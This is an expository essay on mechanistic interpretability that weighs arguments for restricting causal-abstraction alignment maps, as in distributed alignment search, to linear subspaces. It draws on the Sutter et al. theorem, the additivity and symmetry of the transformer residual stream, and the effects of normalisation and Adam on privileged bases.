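# Arguments for restricting causal alignment maps to linear subspaces

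## What an alignment map is, and what it means for one to be linear

Causal abstraction is a way of testing whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. A researcher writes down an algorithm with a few named variables, proposes a place inside the network for each variable, and then intervenes on both systems in matching ways. If every intervention changes the network's answer just as the matching one changes the algorithm's answer, the algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of the network. The alignment map is the function that specifies where the variables are. It re-describes the network's internal state in new coordinates and assigns some of them to each variable. Most researchers require this function to be linear, but people in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, disagree about whether that requirement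 is justified.

### Algorithms and networks as causal models

The standard test case is a puzzle about four objects, hierarchical equality. The answer is True if the first two objects stand in the same relation as the last two:

$$y = ((x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4))$$

(A, A, B, B) gives True because both pairs match, and (A, B, C, D) gives True because neither does. (A, B, C, C) gives False. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) borrowed the task from developmental and cognitive psychology, where it is used to test relational reasoning. The obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, $Y_1 = (x_1 = x_2)$ and $Y_2 = (x_3 = x_4)$, then checks whether they agree. Other algorithms give the same answers, so we can't distinguish them from this one by inputs and outputs alone. One computes only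 $Y_1$ and leaves the rest to the last step, and another copies $x_1$ and does all the computation in the last step.

In *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018), a causal model consists of variables, a range of values for each, and an equation that computes each variable from the others. An intervention sets chosen variables to chosen values and leaves the other equations unchanged. For example, on the input (A, A, B, C), $Y_1$ is True, $Y_2$ is False and the answer is False. Setting $Y_1$ to False changes the answer to True, even though the input is the same.

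A neural network is a causal model too, with one variable per neuron, so we can ask when a smaller causal model, such as an algorithm, describes it. Beckers and Halpern give the example of an election. The detailed model has 99 voters and two advertisements, and the coarse one keeps only the vote totals of three groups and the winner. Running an advertisement means the same thing in both models, but forcing voter 3 to vote yes has no clear counterpart in the coarse one, so they have to exclude it from the allowed interventions. Similarly, overwriting one neuron may correspond to nothing in the algorithm.

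The version of the relation that Beckers and Halpern expected to be most useful is constructive abstraction. It sorts the low-level variables into separate cells, one for each high-level variable, with a function that translates the contents of the cell into a value of that variable. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, also allow a leftover cell of low-level variables that the algorithm ignores. Write $L$ for the network, $H$ for the algorithm, $\tau$ for the translation of states and $\omega$ for the translation of interventions. The condition is then

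$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_I)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(I)})$$

for every intervention $I$ that has a translation. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

### Swapping values between two runs

An experimenter could set a hidden state (the vector of activations at one layer) to any vector, but most vectors never arise when the network processes real inputs. The interchange intervention avoids this by taking its values from another run. While the network processes a base input, the experimenter replaces part of its hidden state with the value that part has on a source input.

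Suppose the base input is (A, A, B, C), the source input is (D, E, F, F), and the hypothesis places $Y_1$ in some part of layer 1. $Y_1$ is False on the source and $Y_2$ is False on the base, so the algorithm answers True when it takes $Y_1$ from the source and keeps $Y_2$ from the base. The experimenter copies the matching part of layer 1 from the source run into the base run, runs the later layers, and checks whether the network also answers True. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. For a task with two balanced answers, chance is about 50%.

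IIA is an average, so it can be high even when one class of swaps always fails. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), which also treated abstraction as a matter of degree, instead measured the largest discrepancy over all interventions.

### Distributed alignment search

Early applications to networks looked for each variable in its own group of neurons by testing candidate groups one at a time. The search was slow, and it assumed that neurons divide neatly among variables. But interpretability researchers have known for decades that a single neuron can help represent several concepts. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the 2023 paper, looks for variables along new axes that may each involve many neurons. For one variable, it works as follows.

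1. Choose the variable, the layer where it might sit, and a number $k$ of coordinates to give it.
2. Run the base and the source through the network and record the hidden states $h_b$ and $h_s$, each with $d$ entries.
3. Multiply both by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates (or reflects) the axes and preserves all lengths and angles.
4. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base state with those of the rotated source state.
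5. Rotate back, put the result into the network and let the remaining layers produce an answer.
6. Compare this answer with the algorithm's answer under the same swap, and adjust the matrix by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch.

The weights of the network stay fixed throughout. Only the matrix learns, and the only signal it gets is the algorithm's counterfactual output.

Steps 3 to 5 collapse into one line. Let the columns of $Q$ be the new axes and $Q_k$ the first $k$ of them. The rotated state is $Q^\top h$, and the whole operation comes to

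$$h' = h_b + P(h_s - h_b), \qquad P = Q_k Q_k^\top$$

where $P$ is the projection onto the $k$-dimensional subspace. The base state moves by the part of the difference that lies in the subspace and keeps everything else.

The smallest example in the DAS paper is a linear network with two hidden neurons that computes the AND of two bits. Its hidden state is the input rotated by 20°, so $h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2$ and $h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$, and it outputs True when $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. The base input (0, 1) has hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1) has hidden state (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the first bit of the base with that of the source gives the algorithm 1 AND 1, so it outputs True.

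Swapping neuron 1 alone gives (0.60, 0.94). The sum is 1.54 and the network outputs False, which counts against the alignment. Swapping along the direction $u = (0.94, 0.34)$ instead, with $P = uu^\top$, gives the right answer. The difference between the two states is (0.94, 0.34), which lies along $u$, so $h' = (0.60, 1.28)$, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs True. If the source input is (1, 0), the difference is (1.28, −0.60), which does not lie along $u$. $P$ projects it to (0.94, 0.34), so $h'$ is the same as before. Both sources have a first bit of 1, and the swap transfers only that bit.

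The neuron swap fails on only this one of the sixteen possible pairs of base and source, so a wrong alignment would score an IIA of 94% for that variable.

On hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer feed-forward network and searched each layer for $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ together. With 16 neurons per layer and $k = 8$ for each variable, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 at layer 1, 0.57 at layer 2 and 0.50 at layer 3. With $k = 1$ it reached 0.88 at layer 1. At the same layer, the brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. IIA for the algorithm that only copies $x_1$ stayed at chance. These results are the best of three runs, scored on the data used to train the rotation, and at $k = 8$ the two variables together fill the whole layer. Even so, the gap between 1.00 and 0.60 is a good reason not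 to restrict alignments to groups of neurons.

### Four families of map

Rotations are one of several families of alignment maps. The list below orders the families from most to least restricted, and each contains the one above it.

| Family | Alignment map | Where a variable sits |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | $\phi(h) = h$ | a group of neurons |
| Orthogonal | $\phi(h) = Q^\top h$, with $Q$ orthogonal | a subspace at right angles to those of the other variables |
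| Invertible linear | $\phi(h) = Ah$, with $A$ invertible | a subspace at any angle to the others |
| Nonlinear | any invertible $\phi$ | in general, a curved surface |

In this literature, "linear" usually means orthogonal (the second row). *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares identity, linear and nonlinear maps on hierarchical equality. Its linear maps are all orthogonal matrices, and its nonlinear maps are reversible neural networks. Invertible linear maps that need not be orthogonal (the third row) rarely get separate treatment. Independent variables can have non-orthogonal subspaces, because any invertible matrix gives coordinates that an experimenter can swap one block at a time. However, *Distributed Alignment Search* (Laird, 2024), an introductory course page, infers that the subspaces must be orthogonal.

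In the DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues define the distributed swap for any invertible function, but use rotations in their experiments. They remark that a nonlinear map would also work if it were invertible and differentiable, but that it would be harder to implement efficiently, which is a purely practical reason for linearity.

### What exactly is linear

With a linear map, the hidden state splits into a sum of parts, one for each variable and one for whatever is left over:

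$$h = h_{Y_1} + h_{Y_2} + h_{\text{rest}}$$

Each part lies in its own fixed subspace. Swapping $Y_1$ replaces one term of the sum, and the same matrix $P$ performs the swap for every base and every source. For an invertible linear map $A$ that is not orthogonal, $P$ becomes $A^{-1}D_kA$, which is still fixed, where $D_k$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and zeroes the rest. Adding a constant vector to the map changes nothing, because the constant cancels in the difference. With a nonlinear map there is in general no such matrix, and how far and in which direction the state moves can depend on where the base state was.

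This claim concerns only how variables separate from each other, not how the values of a single variable are arranged inside its subspace. The function that translates the $k$ coordinates into a value is unconstrained, and in practice nobody fits it. In the 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues define it by lookup. They run an input, read off the coordinates, and label them with the value the algorithm's variable takes on that input. The lookup fails only if two inputs share the same coordinates but differ in the variable's value, in which case the abstraction does not hold.

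Suppose $Y_1$ has a two-dimensional subspace in which every unequal pair lands near the origin and every equal pair lands somewhere on a ring around it. No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear classifier would do badly on these two coordinates. A swap would still work as long as the later layers respond to the distance from the origin, so a linear alignment map is compatible with a nonlinear code.

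The experiments show something like this freedom. Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to BERT, a pretrained language model, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another when a single word changes. One variable recorded whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". A subspace with 256 of the 768 dimensions at layer 9 gave an IIA of 1.00. They then found that this subspace could be split almost perfectly (0.98) into smaller subspaces, one for each word's identity. So the subspace held the two words, and whether one entailed the other was only implicit in the pair. The same test on the equality network gave 0.51, or chance, which suggests that the network there stores the relation itself. Both cases pass the linear test perfectly, even though their subspaces hold different kinds of information.

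### The transformer layer

In the equality network, each layer's output replaces the previous layer's. Nearly all language models are transformers, and several arguments for linear maps start from how a transformer layer reads and writes. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations, shown below with column vectors and the normalisation written in.

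At every token position the model keeps a vector $h$, the residual stream. Layer $\ell$ updates it twice, by addition:

$$m = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}(N(h_{\ell-1})), \qquad h_\ell = m + \mathrm{MLP}(N(m))$$

$N$ is layer normalisation. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, entry by entry:

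$$N(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \mu(h)}{\sigma(h)} + \beta$$

Some models, Llama 2 among them, skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square. Attention is the step that moves information between positions. Writing $n_j$ for the normalised stream at position $j$, each attention head adds to position $i$ the vector

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, n_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q n_i)\cdot(W_K n_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

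where $d_h$ is the width of the head. The MLP, or feed-forward block, works on each position alone, with a nonlinear function $g$ applied entry by entry, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the last state into a score for every word in the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(n) = W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}}\, n), \qquad \text{scores} = W_U\, N(h_L)$$

Components communicate across layers and positions only through this stream, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition. Every component reads the stream through a matrix and writes to it by adding. The nonlinear steps are the softmax, the function $g$ and the division by $\sigma$. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes normalisation followed by $W_U$ as the model's "final linear readout", but that readout is strictly linear only while $\sigma$ stays constant.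 A swap changes the hidden state, so it can also change $\sigma$.

The definitions above do not require the map to be linear. Geiger and colleagues say in the 2025 paper that the theory should not have linearity built in and that experiments should decide which decompositions are useful. Sutter and colleagues agree that the definition does not require linearity, but they prove, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that any network can be aligned with any algorithm if the map is unrestricted. Any justification for requiring linearity must therefore come from outside the definition of causal abstraction.

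## Why some restriction is needed, and whether that favours linearity

The most direct argument for linear maps runs as follows.

1. If any invertible function may serve as an alignment map, every network implements every algorithm that solves the same task, so finding an alignment tells us nothing about the network.
2. Linear maps do not have this problem.
3. Therefore alignment maps should be linear.

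Steps 1 and 2 hold up fairly well, but step 3 doesn't follow from them. Many other restrictions would also prevent trivial alignments, and the argument includes no reason to prefer linearity.

### Changing the coordinates can change the algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a small circuit to show what can go wrong. It takes four bits and stores two intermediate values. The first, $d_1$, records whether the first two bits match. The second, $d_2$, holds the final answer to the hierarchical equality question, and the output copies $d_2$. No variable in the circuit records whether the last two bits match.

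Now keep $d_1$, and replace $d_2$ with a new coordinate that is 1 when $d_1 = d_2$ and 0 otherwise. The new coordinate is 1 exactly when the last two bits match. The replacement loses no information, because the new pair determines $d_2$. In these coordinates the circuit becomes the familiar algorithm that computes both equalities and then compares them. But intervening on the new coordinate is an intervention on the answer. To make the last two bits "not match" while $d_1$ stays at 1, the experimenter has to set $d_2$ to 0, which sets the answer to False.

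A linear map can't do this recoding, even with a constant added, because the new coordinate has to be 1 at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and 0 at $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$.

### The theorem

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues guarantees that a suitable recoding exists, given five assumptions.

1. We can list all the inputs one by one. This holds for text and for digital images, but not for networks that take arbitrary real numbers.
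2. Two different inputs never produce the same hidden state, in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one hidden state from which the later layers give that answer outright, without a tie.
4. The network is wide and deep enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task on ordinary inputs.

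The proof builds the alignment map as a kind of lookup table. In the hierarchical equality task, with $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ in the same layer, we can number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each input has its own hidden state, so the map can send the state of input $n$ to the coordinates $(n, n, n, \dots)$. We assign coordinate 1 to $Y_1$ and coordinate 2 to $Y_2$, and the algorithm ignores the others. Any single coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can look up the value of $Y_1$ for that input.

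In the earlier swap of $Y_1$ from (D, E, F, F) into (A, A, B, C), let the base be input 17 and the source be input 42. The swap produces the coordinates $(42, 17, 17, \dots)$. No input has these coordinates, because a real input's coordinates are all equal, so we can choose which hidden state the inverse map returns for them. The algorithm outputs True after this swap, so we choose a hidden state from which the network also outputs True. Assumption 3 guarantees that one exists. Because the later layers are continuous, all states in a region around it give the same output. The region contains uncountably many states and there are only countably many swaps, so each swap can be assigned a different state, which keeps the map invertible. For algorithms with variables in several layers, the proof repeats the construction one layer at a time.

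In this construction, the inverse map already contains the algorithm's answer to every possible swap, so the network only has to turn each hidden state into the corresponding answer.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists. As Sutter and colleagues point out, the map needs perfect information about the hidden states and the network, which they call a form of "extreme overfitting", and there is no guarantee that it can be learned from limited data. The map in the proof may also jump arbitrarily between neighbouring states, whereas the reversible networks that researchers train as nonlinear maps are continuous and have a fixed size. So the theorem alone doesn't show whether trained nonlinear maps are uninformative.

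### Whether transformers keep their inputs apart

Assumption 2 looks like the weakest of the five, because a transformer's normalisation layers and attention heads can send different vectors to the same output, so some prompts might end up in the same state. However, Sutter and colleagues prove that, with probability one, a newly initialised transformer gives any two different inputs different states across a whole layer. They conjecture that the same holds at a single token position.

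Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token, including in trained models. They treat the squared distance between two prompts' final hidden states as a function of the model's parameters. If the activation function is smooth enough, as GELU is, this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. The distance isn't zero everywhere, since they can construct parameters that separate the two prompts, so a random initialisation has zero probability of making the hidden states equal. They then show that this probability stays zero after any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes below 1, because training can't concentrate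 the distribution of parameters on the set where collisions happen.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic and doesn't cover quantised models or activation functions with a kink. Someone could also deliberately create a collision, for instance by giving two words identical embeddings. But Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of tests on six language models and found no collisions.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that transformers are not invertible as functions on arbitrary vectors. They are invertible only on the inputs they actually receive, which is enough for the proof if all the algorithm's variables are in one layer. So the assumption is quite safe for language models, and step 1 of the argument is sound as a statement about what maps exist.

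### What trained maps find

Sutter and colleagues repeated the original DAS experiment with increasingly powerful alignment maps. They trained networks of the original size on hierarchical equality until each was more than 99% accurate, then trained the maps on 1.28 million swaps and scored them on 10,000 new ones. With rotations, IIA dropped sharply in the third layer, as in the 2023 DAS paper. With a ten-layer reversible network, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. So the conclusion that the two equality variables are encoded in the early layers depends on the class of map.

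With eight coordinates per variable, the most complex maps also got above 80% IIA in the first layer of an untrained network with random weights (the best of five runs). Such a network hasn't learned to compare anything, so the map must account for most of the score.

Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in language models. They used indirect object identification, a task in which the model reads something like "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. They tested it on four Pythia models, which are open language models, ranging from 31 to 410 million parameters. They intervened in the middle layer and gave the variable half of the dimensions. Only the two larger models learn the task, yet nonlinear maps aligned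 the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of all four sizes. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can solve the task.

The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map reached almost perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including those before that step. Linear maps got close to perfect IIA only on the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

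However, the training and test sentences in this experiment used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names the maps hadn't been trained on, no nonlinear map they trained worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, nonlinear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps scored reasonably high. This suggests that the maps for untrained models had largely memorised how particular names look in the hidden state. It also means that testing on new names can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one without requiring the maps to be linear.

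On the trained equality networks, the nonlinear maps also failed to align the algorithm that copies the first object, and IIA stayed around 50%. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists if its assumptions hold, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the reason. They found no collisions among 1.28 million inputs. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, the map reached 99% on those swaps, but when trained on the full set, it never got past 55% even on its training data. Their explanation is that a ten-layer map lacks the capacity to fit the very complicated function in the proof.

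### Why rotations resist

Step 2 of the argument holds because a linear map rules out the proof's method of choosing a hidden state separately for each swap. With a linear map, the swap always gives $h_b + P(h_s - h_b)$, so fixing $P$ determines the result of every swap.

Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that they had trained to use a known algorithm. The task has six objects in three pairs, and the answer is True if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does. One algorithm computes two ANDs, each combining the middle pair with an outer pair, and then takes their OR. Another computes whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair does, and then takes a single AND. They trained one network to store the variables of the two-AND algorithm in its second layer. With rotations as the alignment maps, that algorithm scored perfectly and the other scored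 about 0.75. They trained a second network on the single-AND algorithm instead, and there the two-AND algorithm scored about 0.65 with rotations. With nonlinear maps, both algorithms scored nearly perfectly in both networks.

This is the best evidence for step 2, but the experiment's design favours linear maps. Training made the network store each variable in its own group of neurons, which is the simplest kind of linear code. If training had produced a nonlinear code instead, rotations might well have missed the correct algorithm.

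*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even rotations, a restricted kind of linear map, can fit spurious features. How much freedom a linear map has also depends on how many dimensions the experimenter gives each variable. So we should read step 2 as claiming only that linear maps don't align every network with every algorithm, since they can still align a network with the wrong one.

### Other restrictions would also work

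The construction in the proof needs very flexible maps, so almost any small class of maps blocks it, including identity maps and nonlinear maps of limited size. In the experiments above, the ten-layer reversible networks were one such restricted nonlinear class, and they did not align the model with the first-object algorithm. On the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, nonlinear maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only as training went on, so the alignment that small nonlinear maps achieve also depends on what the network has learned.

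In the third layer of the equality network, the obstacle may be that a rotation's projection $P$ never lengthens a vector, rather than linearity itself. If two source inputs have nearly the same hidden state, swapping from either one gives nearly the same result. The inputs (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) share an answer but differ in $Y_1$, so swapping $Y_1$ from each should give opposite answers. There is little need for the network to keep their hidden states far apart just before it outputs its answer, and if they are close, no rotation can produce those opposite answers.

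Sutter and colleagues measured distances that fit this explanation. In the third layer, the closest states with different answers were about 0.089 apart. The closest states that differed in $Y_1$ or $Y_2$ were about 0.015 apart, so these must have shared an answer. In the first layer, the two distances were 0.024 and 0.011. The closest pairs are only a rough guide to the rest, but they suggest that the third layer keeps the answer distinct and compresses the two equalities.

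If that's right, the limit on stretching blocks the alignment. Invertible linear maps that aren't orthogonal can stretch small differences by any amount, while a nonlinear map is blocked just as a rotation is if both it and its inverse stretch little. So a criterion other than linearity could reasonably decide which maps are allowed.

Philosophers of mind faced a similar problem long before neural networks became popular, and their best-known solution doesn't involve linearity. On early accounts, a physical system implements a computation if we can map its states to the computation's states so that the transitions match. Hilary Putnam defended an account of this kind in the 1960s, but in 1988 he argued that it makes implementation far too easy. Any ordinary physical system passes through a series of distinct states, and we can label them with the steps of any finite automaton. The labels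 then supply the computational structure, much as the inverse map does in the theorem.

David Chalmers replied that a mapping has to respect more structure. As Geiger, Harding and Icard recount, he described a computation by states with several components, and required the system to have a separate part for each component. The causal relations between the parts have to match the computation's, including for transitions that never actually happen. Causal abstraction already includes both requirements, since each variable gets its own coordinates and interventions test what would have happened otherwise. But the theorem still holds, because an unrestricted alignment map can redraw the boundaries between the parts. So Chalmers's condition needs a further limit on which ways of dividing up the system count. Linearity is one such limit, but his argument doesn't favour it over others.

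### What the authors conclude

Sutter and colleagues are inclined to support the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode features in linear subspaces or along directions, because IIA with linear maps follows the language model's accuracy during training. But they add that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument.

I think the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. A map too weak to compute anything by itself can only use what the network already computes, so its IIA will depend on the network's ability whether or not the network's features are linear. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues take to mean that even a linear map may partly learn the task.

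Probes are small classifiers that predict a property from a hidden state. Researchers who train them argued for years over how complex a probe may be and, by this account, never settled the question.

Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to decide case by case. Researchers who have separate reasons to think the network encodes the relevant features linearly should use linear maps. Without such reasons, they have to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no principled way to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

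## The argument from the additive residual stream

The transformer's architecture may supply a separate reason to use linear maps. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as having "a deeply linear structure", and researchers often cite that structure to defend linear tools. Two arguments start from it. The first is that layers add to the stream, so we can trace the content of a subspace to the components that wrote it. The second is that we can change the stream's coordinates without changing what the network computes, which suggests that an alignment shouldn't depend on individual neurons.

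### Tracing a subspace to the layers that wrote it

Because blocks write by adding, a hidden state is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. A linear projection distributes over a sum:

$$P(x + d) = Px + Pd$$

The residual stream's projection onto a subspace is the sum of the projections of the embedding and each earlier block's output. Nonlinear maps generally don't preserve sums in this way, so according to this argument, only a linear map lets us say which model component supplied a variable's value.

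In a two-dimensional example, the embedding is $e = (1, 0)$, an attention block adds $a = (2, 1)$ and an MLP adds $m = (-1, 2)$, so the state is $h = (2, 3)$. If the alignment map places a variable along the direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, the coordinate of $h$ along $u$ is 3.6. The embedding supplies 0.6 of it, the attention block 2.0 and the MLP 1.0.

Suppose the variable sits in the second coordinate of the nonlinear map $\phi(h) = (h_1,\ h_2 + h_1^2)$, which is invertible because we can subtract the square again. This coordinate is 7 for $h$, but for the three vectors separately it is 1, 5 and 3, which add up to 9. We could instead record how much the coordinate changes as each vector is added. It starts at 1, the attention block raises it to 10 and the MLP lowers it to 7, so attention contributes 9 and the MLP −3. If the MLP's vector had been added before attention's, attention would have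 contributed 5 and the MLP 1. So attention's contribution depends on what the stream already holds.

The same property applies to interchange interventions. Writing $d_i$ for the output of block $i$, the change that a swap makes is

$$P(h_s - h_b) = P(e_s - e_b) + \sum_i P(d_{i,s} - d_{i,b})$$

Once DAS has found a subspace, an experimenter can calculate how much each block contributed to the difference that the swap transfers. This works for any linear $P$, whether or not the subspaces are at right angles.

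Elhage and colleagues also point out that information stays in a subspace until another layer deletes it, so blocks could use different subspaces as separate channels. However, the stream has too few dimensions for every block to have its own channel. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A subspace that holds one variable may therefore also receive unrelated information from many blocks.

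### What additivity leaves open

John Hewitt objects in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that the stream is linear only in the outputs of the blocks, and each output is a nonlinear function of what came before. If an experimenter adds a vector $v$ at one layer, a later state won't be the old state plus $v$, because every block in between reads the altered stream and writes something different. Hewitt adds that even a network without residual connections is a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the latest layer and 0 on the rest, so being such a sum isn't enough to make a network linear.

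The tracing argument still holds despite this objection, because the arithmetic above is valid whatever the blocks compute. But it only shows where a value came from. An alignment map also has to separate the variables, so that swapping one doesn't change the others, and additivity doesn't guarantee that a linear map can do this.

For example, an MLP might store $Y_1$ as the length of the vector it writes and $Y_2$ as its direction. The MLP's four possible outputs are (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2), and we can trace each entirely to that MLP. Suppose the later layers respond correctly only to these four outputs.

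- Swapping $Y_1$ from (2, 0) into (1, 0) has to add (1, 0), so $P$ must leave (1, 0) unchanged.
- Swapping $Y_1$ from (0, 2) into (0, 1) has to add (0, 1), so $P$ must leave (0, 1) unchanged.

Then $P$ leaves everything in the plane unchanged, so every swap transfers $Y_2$ as well. A nonlinear map to length and angle would separate the two variables.

Whether trained transformers store variables like this is an empirical question. Hewitt thinks residual connections probably make it easier for training to find functions that use the additive flow of information, which would explain why adding vectors to the stream often has the intended effect. But that is a hypothesis about training, and he advises judging each method by its results instead of by the architecture.

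### Changing coordinates without changing the network

For the symmetry argument, ignore normalisation for now and write a block as $x + W g(Rx)$, where $R$ reads from the stream, $W$ writes to it and $g$ is the nonlinear step. Choose any invertible matrix $M$. Replace every read matrix $R$ with $RM^{-1}$ and every write matrix $W$ with $MW$, treating the embedding as a write and the unembedding as a read. If the stream now holds $Mx$, the block produces

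$$Mx + MW g(RM^{-1}Mx) = M(x + W g(Rx))$$

Every state of the new network is $M$ times the corresponding state of the old one, and the outputs are identical. The 2021 paper made this point for rotations, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) made it for any full-rank $M$ in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They conclude that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning there is no reason to expect its individual coordinates to represent anything in particular.

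Suppose neuron 5 of the stream holds $Y_1$ in the original network. After the change of coordinates, $Y_1$ will usually be spread over many neurons. A researcher who considers only groups of neurons would find $Y_1$ in the original network and miss it in the other, even though both networks do the same thing. To treat them alike, the class of alignment maps has to be closed under the change, meaning that if it contains $\phi$, it must also contain $\phi$ applied after $M^{-1}$. Starting from the identity map, closure under every invertible $M$ gives all invertible linear maps, while closure under rotations alone gives the orthogonal maps.

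This is a good argument against restricting alignments to groups of neurons, but it gives no reason to stop at linear maps, because larger classes are also closed under rotation. Examples are the class of all invertible functions and the class of maps that apply a rotation followed by a reversible network of fixed size. The second class is closed because a further rotation merges with the first.

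### What normalisation does to the symmetry

Normalisation breaks the symmetry for most choices of $M$, but not for rotations. RMS normalisation (division by the root mean square) turns the state (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13). Rotating the state by 90° gives (−4, 3), which normalises to (−1.13, 0.85), the same result rotated by 90°. This holds for any rotation, because rotations preserve length. Proofs in *ARO* (2026) and *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) extend this result to whole transformers.

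Now let $M$ double the first coordinate. The state becomes (6, 4), which normalises to (1.18, 0.78). Preserving the symmetry would require (1.70, 1.13), so the vector has the right direction but only 0.69 times the right length. For the state (4, 3) the factor is 0.59. Since the factor varies with the state, no fixed correction to the read matrices can compensate for it.

Most models complicate this further by learning a separate scale for each coordinate. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, worked out which orthogonal changes of coordinates remain exact symmetries if the scales stay where they are. With RMS normalisation, we can still reorder the coordinates and flip the sign of any of them. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so we can still reorder the coordinates but must flip either all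 the signs or none. Allowed changes altered the output scores of seven models by at most about 0.0001, while flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses layer normalisation, altered them by about 106.

However, the scales are a diagonal matrix that acts just before a read matrix, so multiplying the two together restores the rotations. Similarly, every block reads the stream after centring, so we can instead subtract the mean from what each component writes without changing the result. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) both describe this rewriting.

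| Normalisation | Exact symmetries as the model stores its weights | After folding scales and centring into the weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | any invertible $M$ | any invertible $M$ |
| RMS, one scale for all coordinates | rotations | rotations |
| RMS, one scale per coordinate | reordering and individual sign flips | rotations |
| Layer normalisation | reordering and one overall sign flip | rotations |

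An alignment map depends only on the hidden states and their effects, so where a model stores its scales doesn't matter here, though it does for copying a list of neurons from one model to another, which is Sweeney's concern. The right-hand column is therefore the relevant one, and the exact symmetry favours rotations over general $M$. That alone doesn't justify excluding non-orthogonal maps, since a class of maps can be larger than the symmetry requires.

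### Special coordinates in trained transformers

The symmetry concerns which functions a transformer can compute, but training might still favour some coordinates. Tim Dettmers had found that certain coordinates of the stream in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If features pointed in random directions, their magnitude would be spread over all the coordinates. Elhage and colleagues investigated this in 2023 using a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream dimensions. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached an absolute value above 6 somewhere in the test batch.

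They also measured kurtosis, which is high when a set of numbers contains extreme values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and so should the coordinates of a state if every feature points in a random direction. The model's kurtosis was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same states.

They then looked for the cause of the outliers. Replacing layer normalisation with a version that treats all directions alike didn't remove them. Rotating the weights of a trained model barely changed its loss, so rounding errors in the forward pass weren't responsible either. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the blocks. It learned just as well, but the outliers appeared in the coordinates the blocks used and not in the stream. They mainly suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales each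 parameter's update separately, but they didn't claim to have proved it.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, explains how Adam could have this effect. Adam squares gradients entry by entry, which is compatible with reordering coordinates and flipping signs but not with a general rotation. Singh trained copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function and differed only by rotations inside the attention heads. The copies stayed indistinguishable under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training their combined query and key weights differed by 56%. These rotations are internal to the heads, so the experiment supports the mechanism but does not test it on the residual stream.

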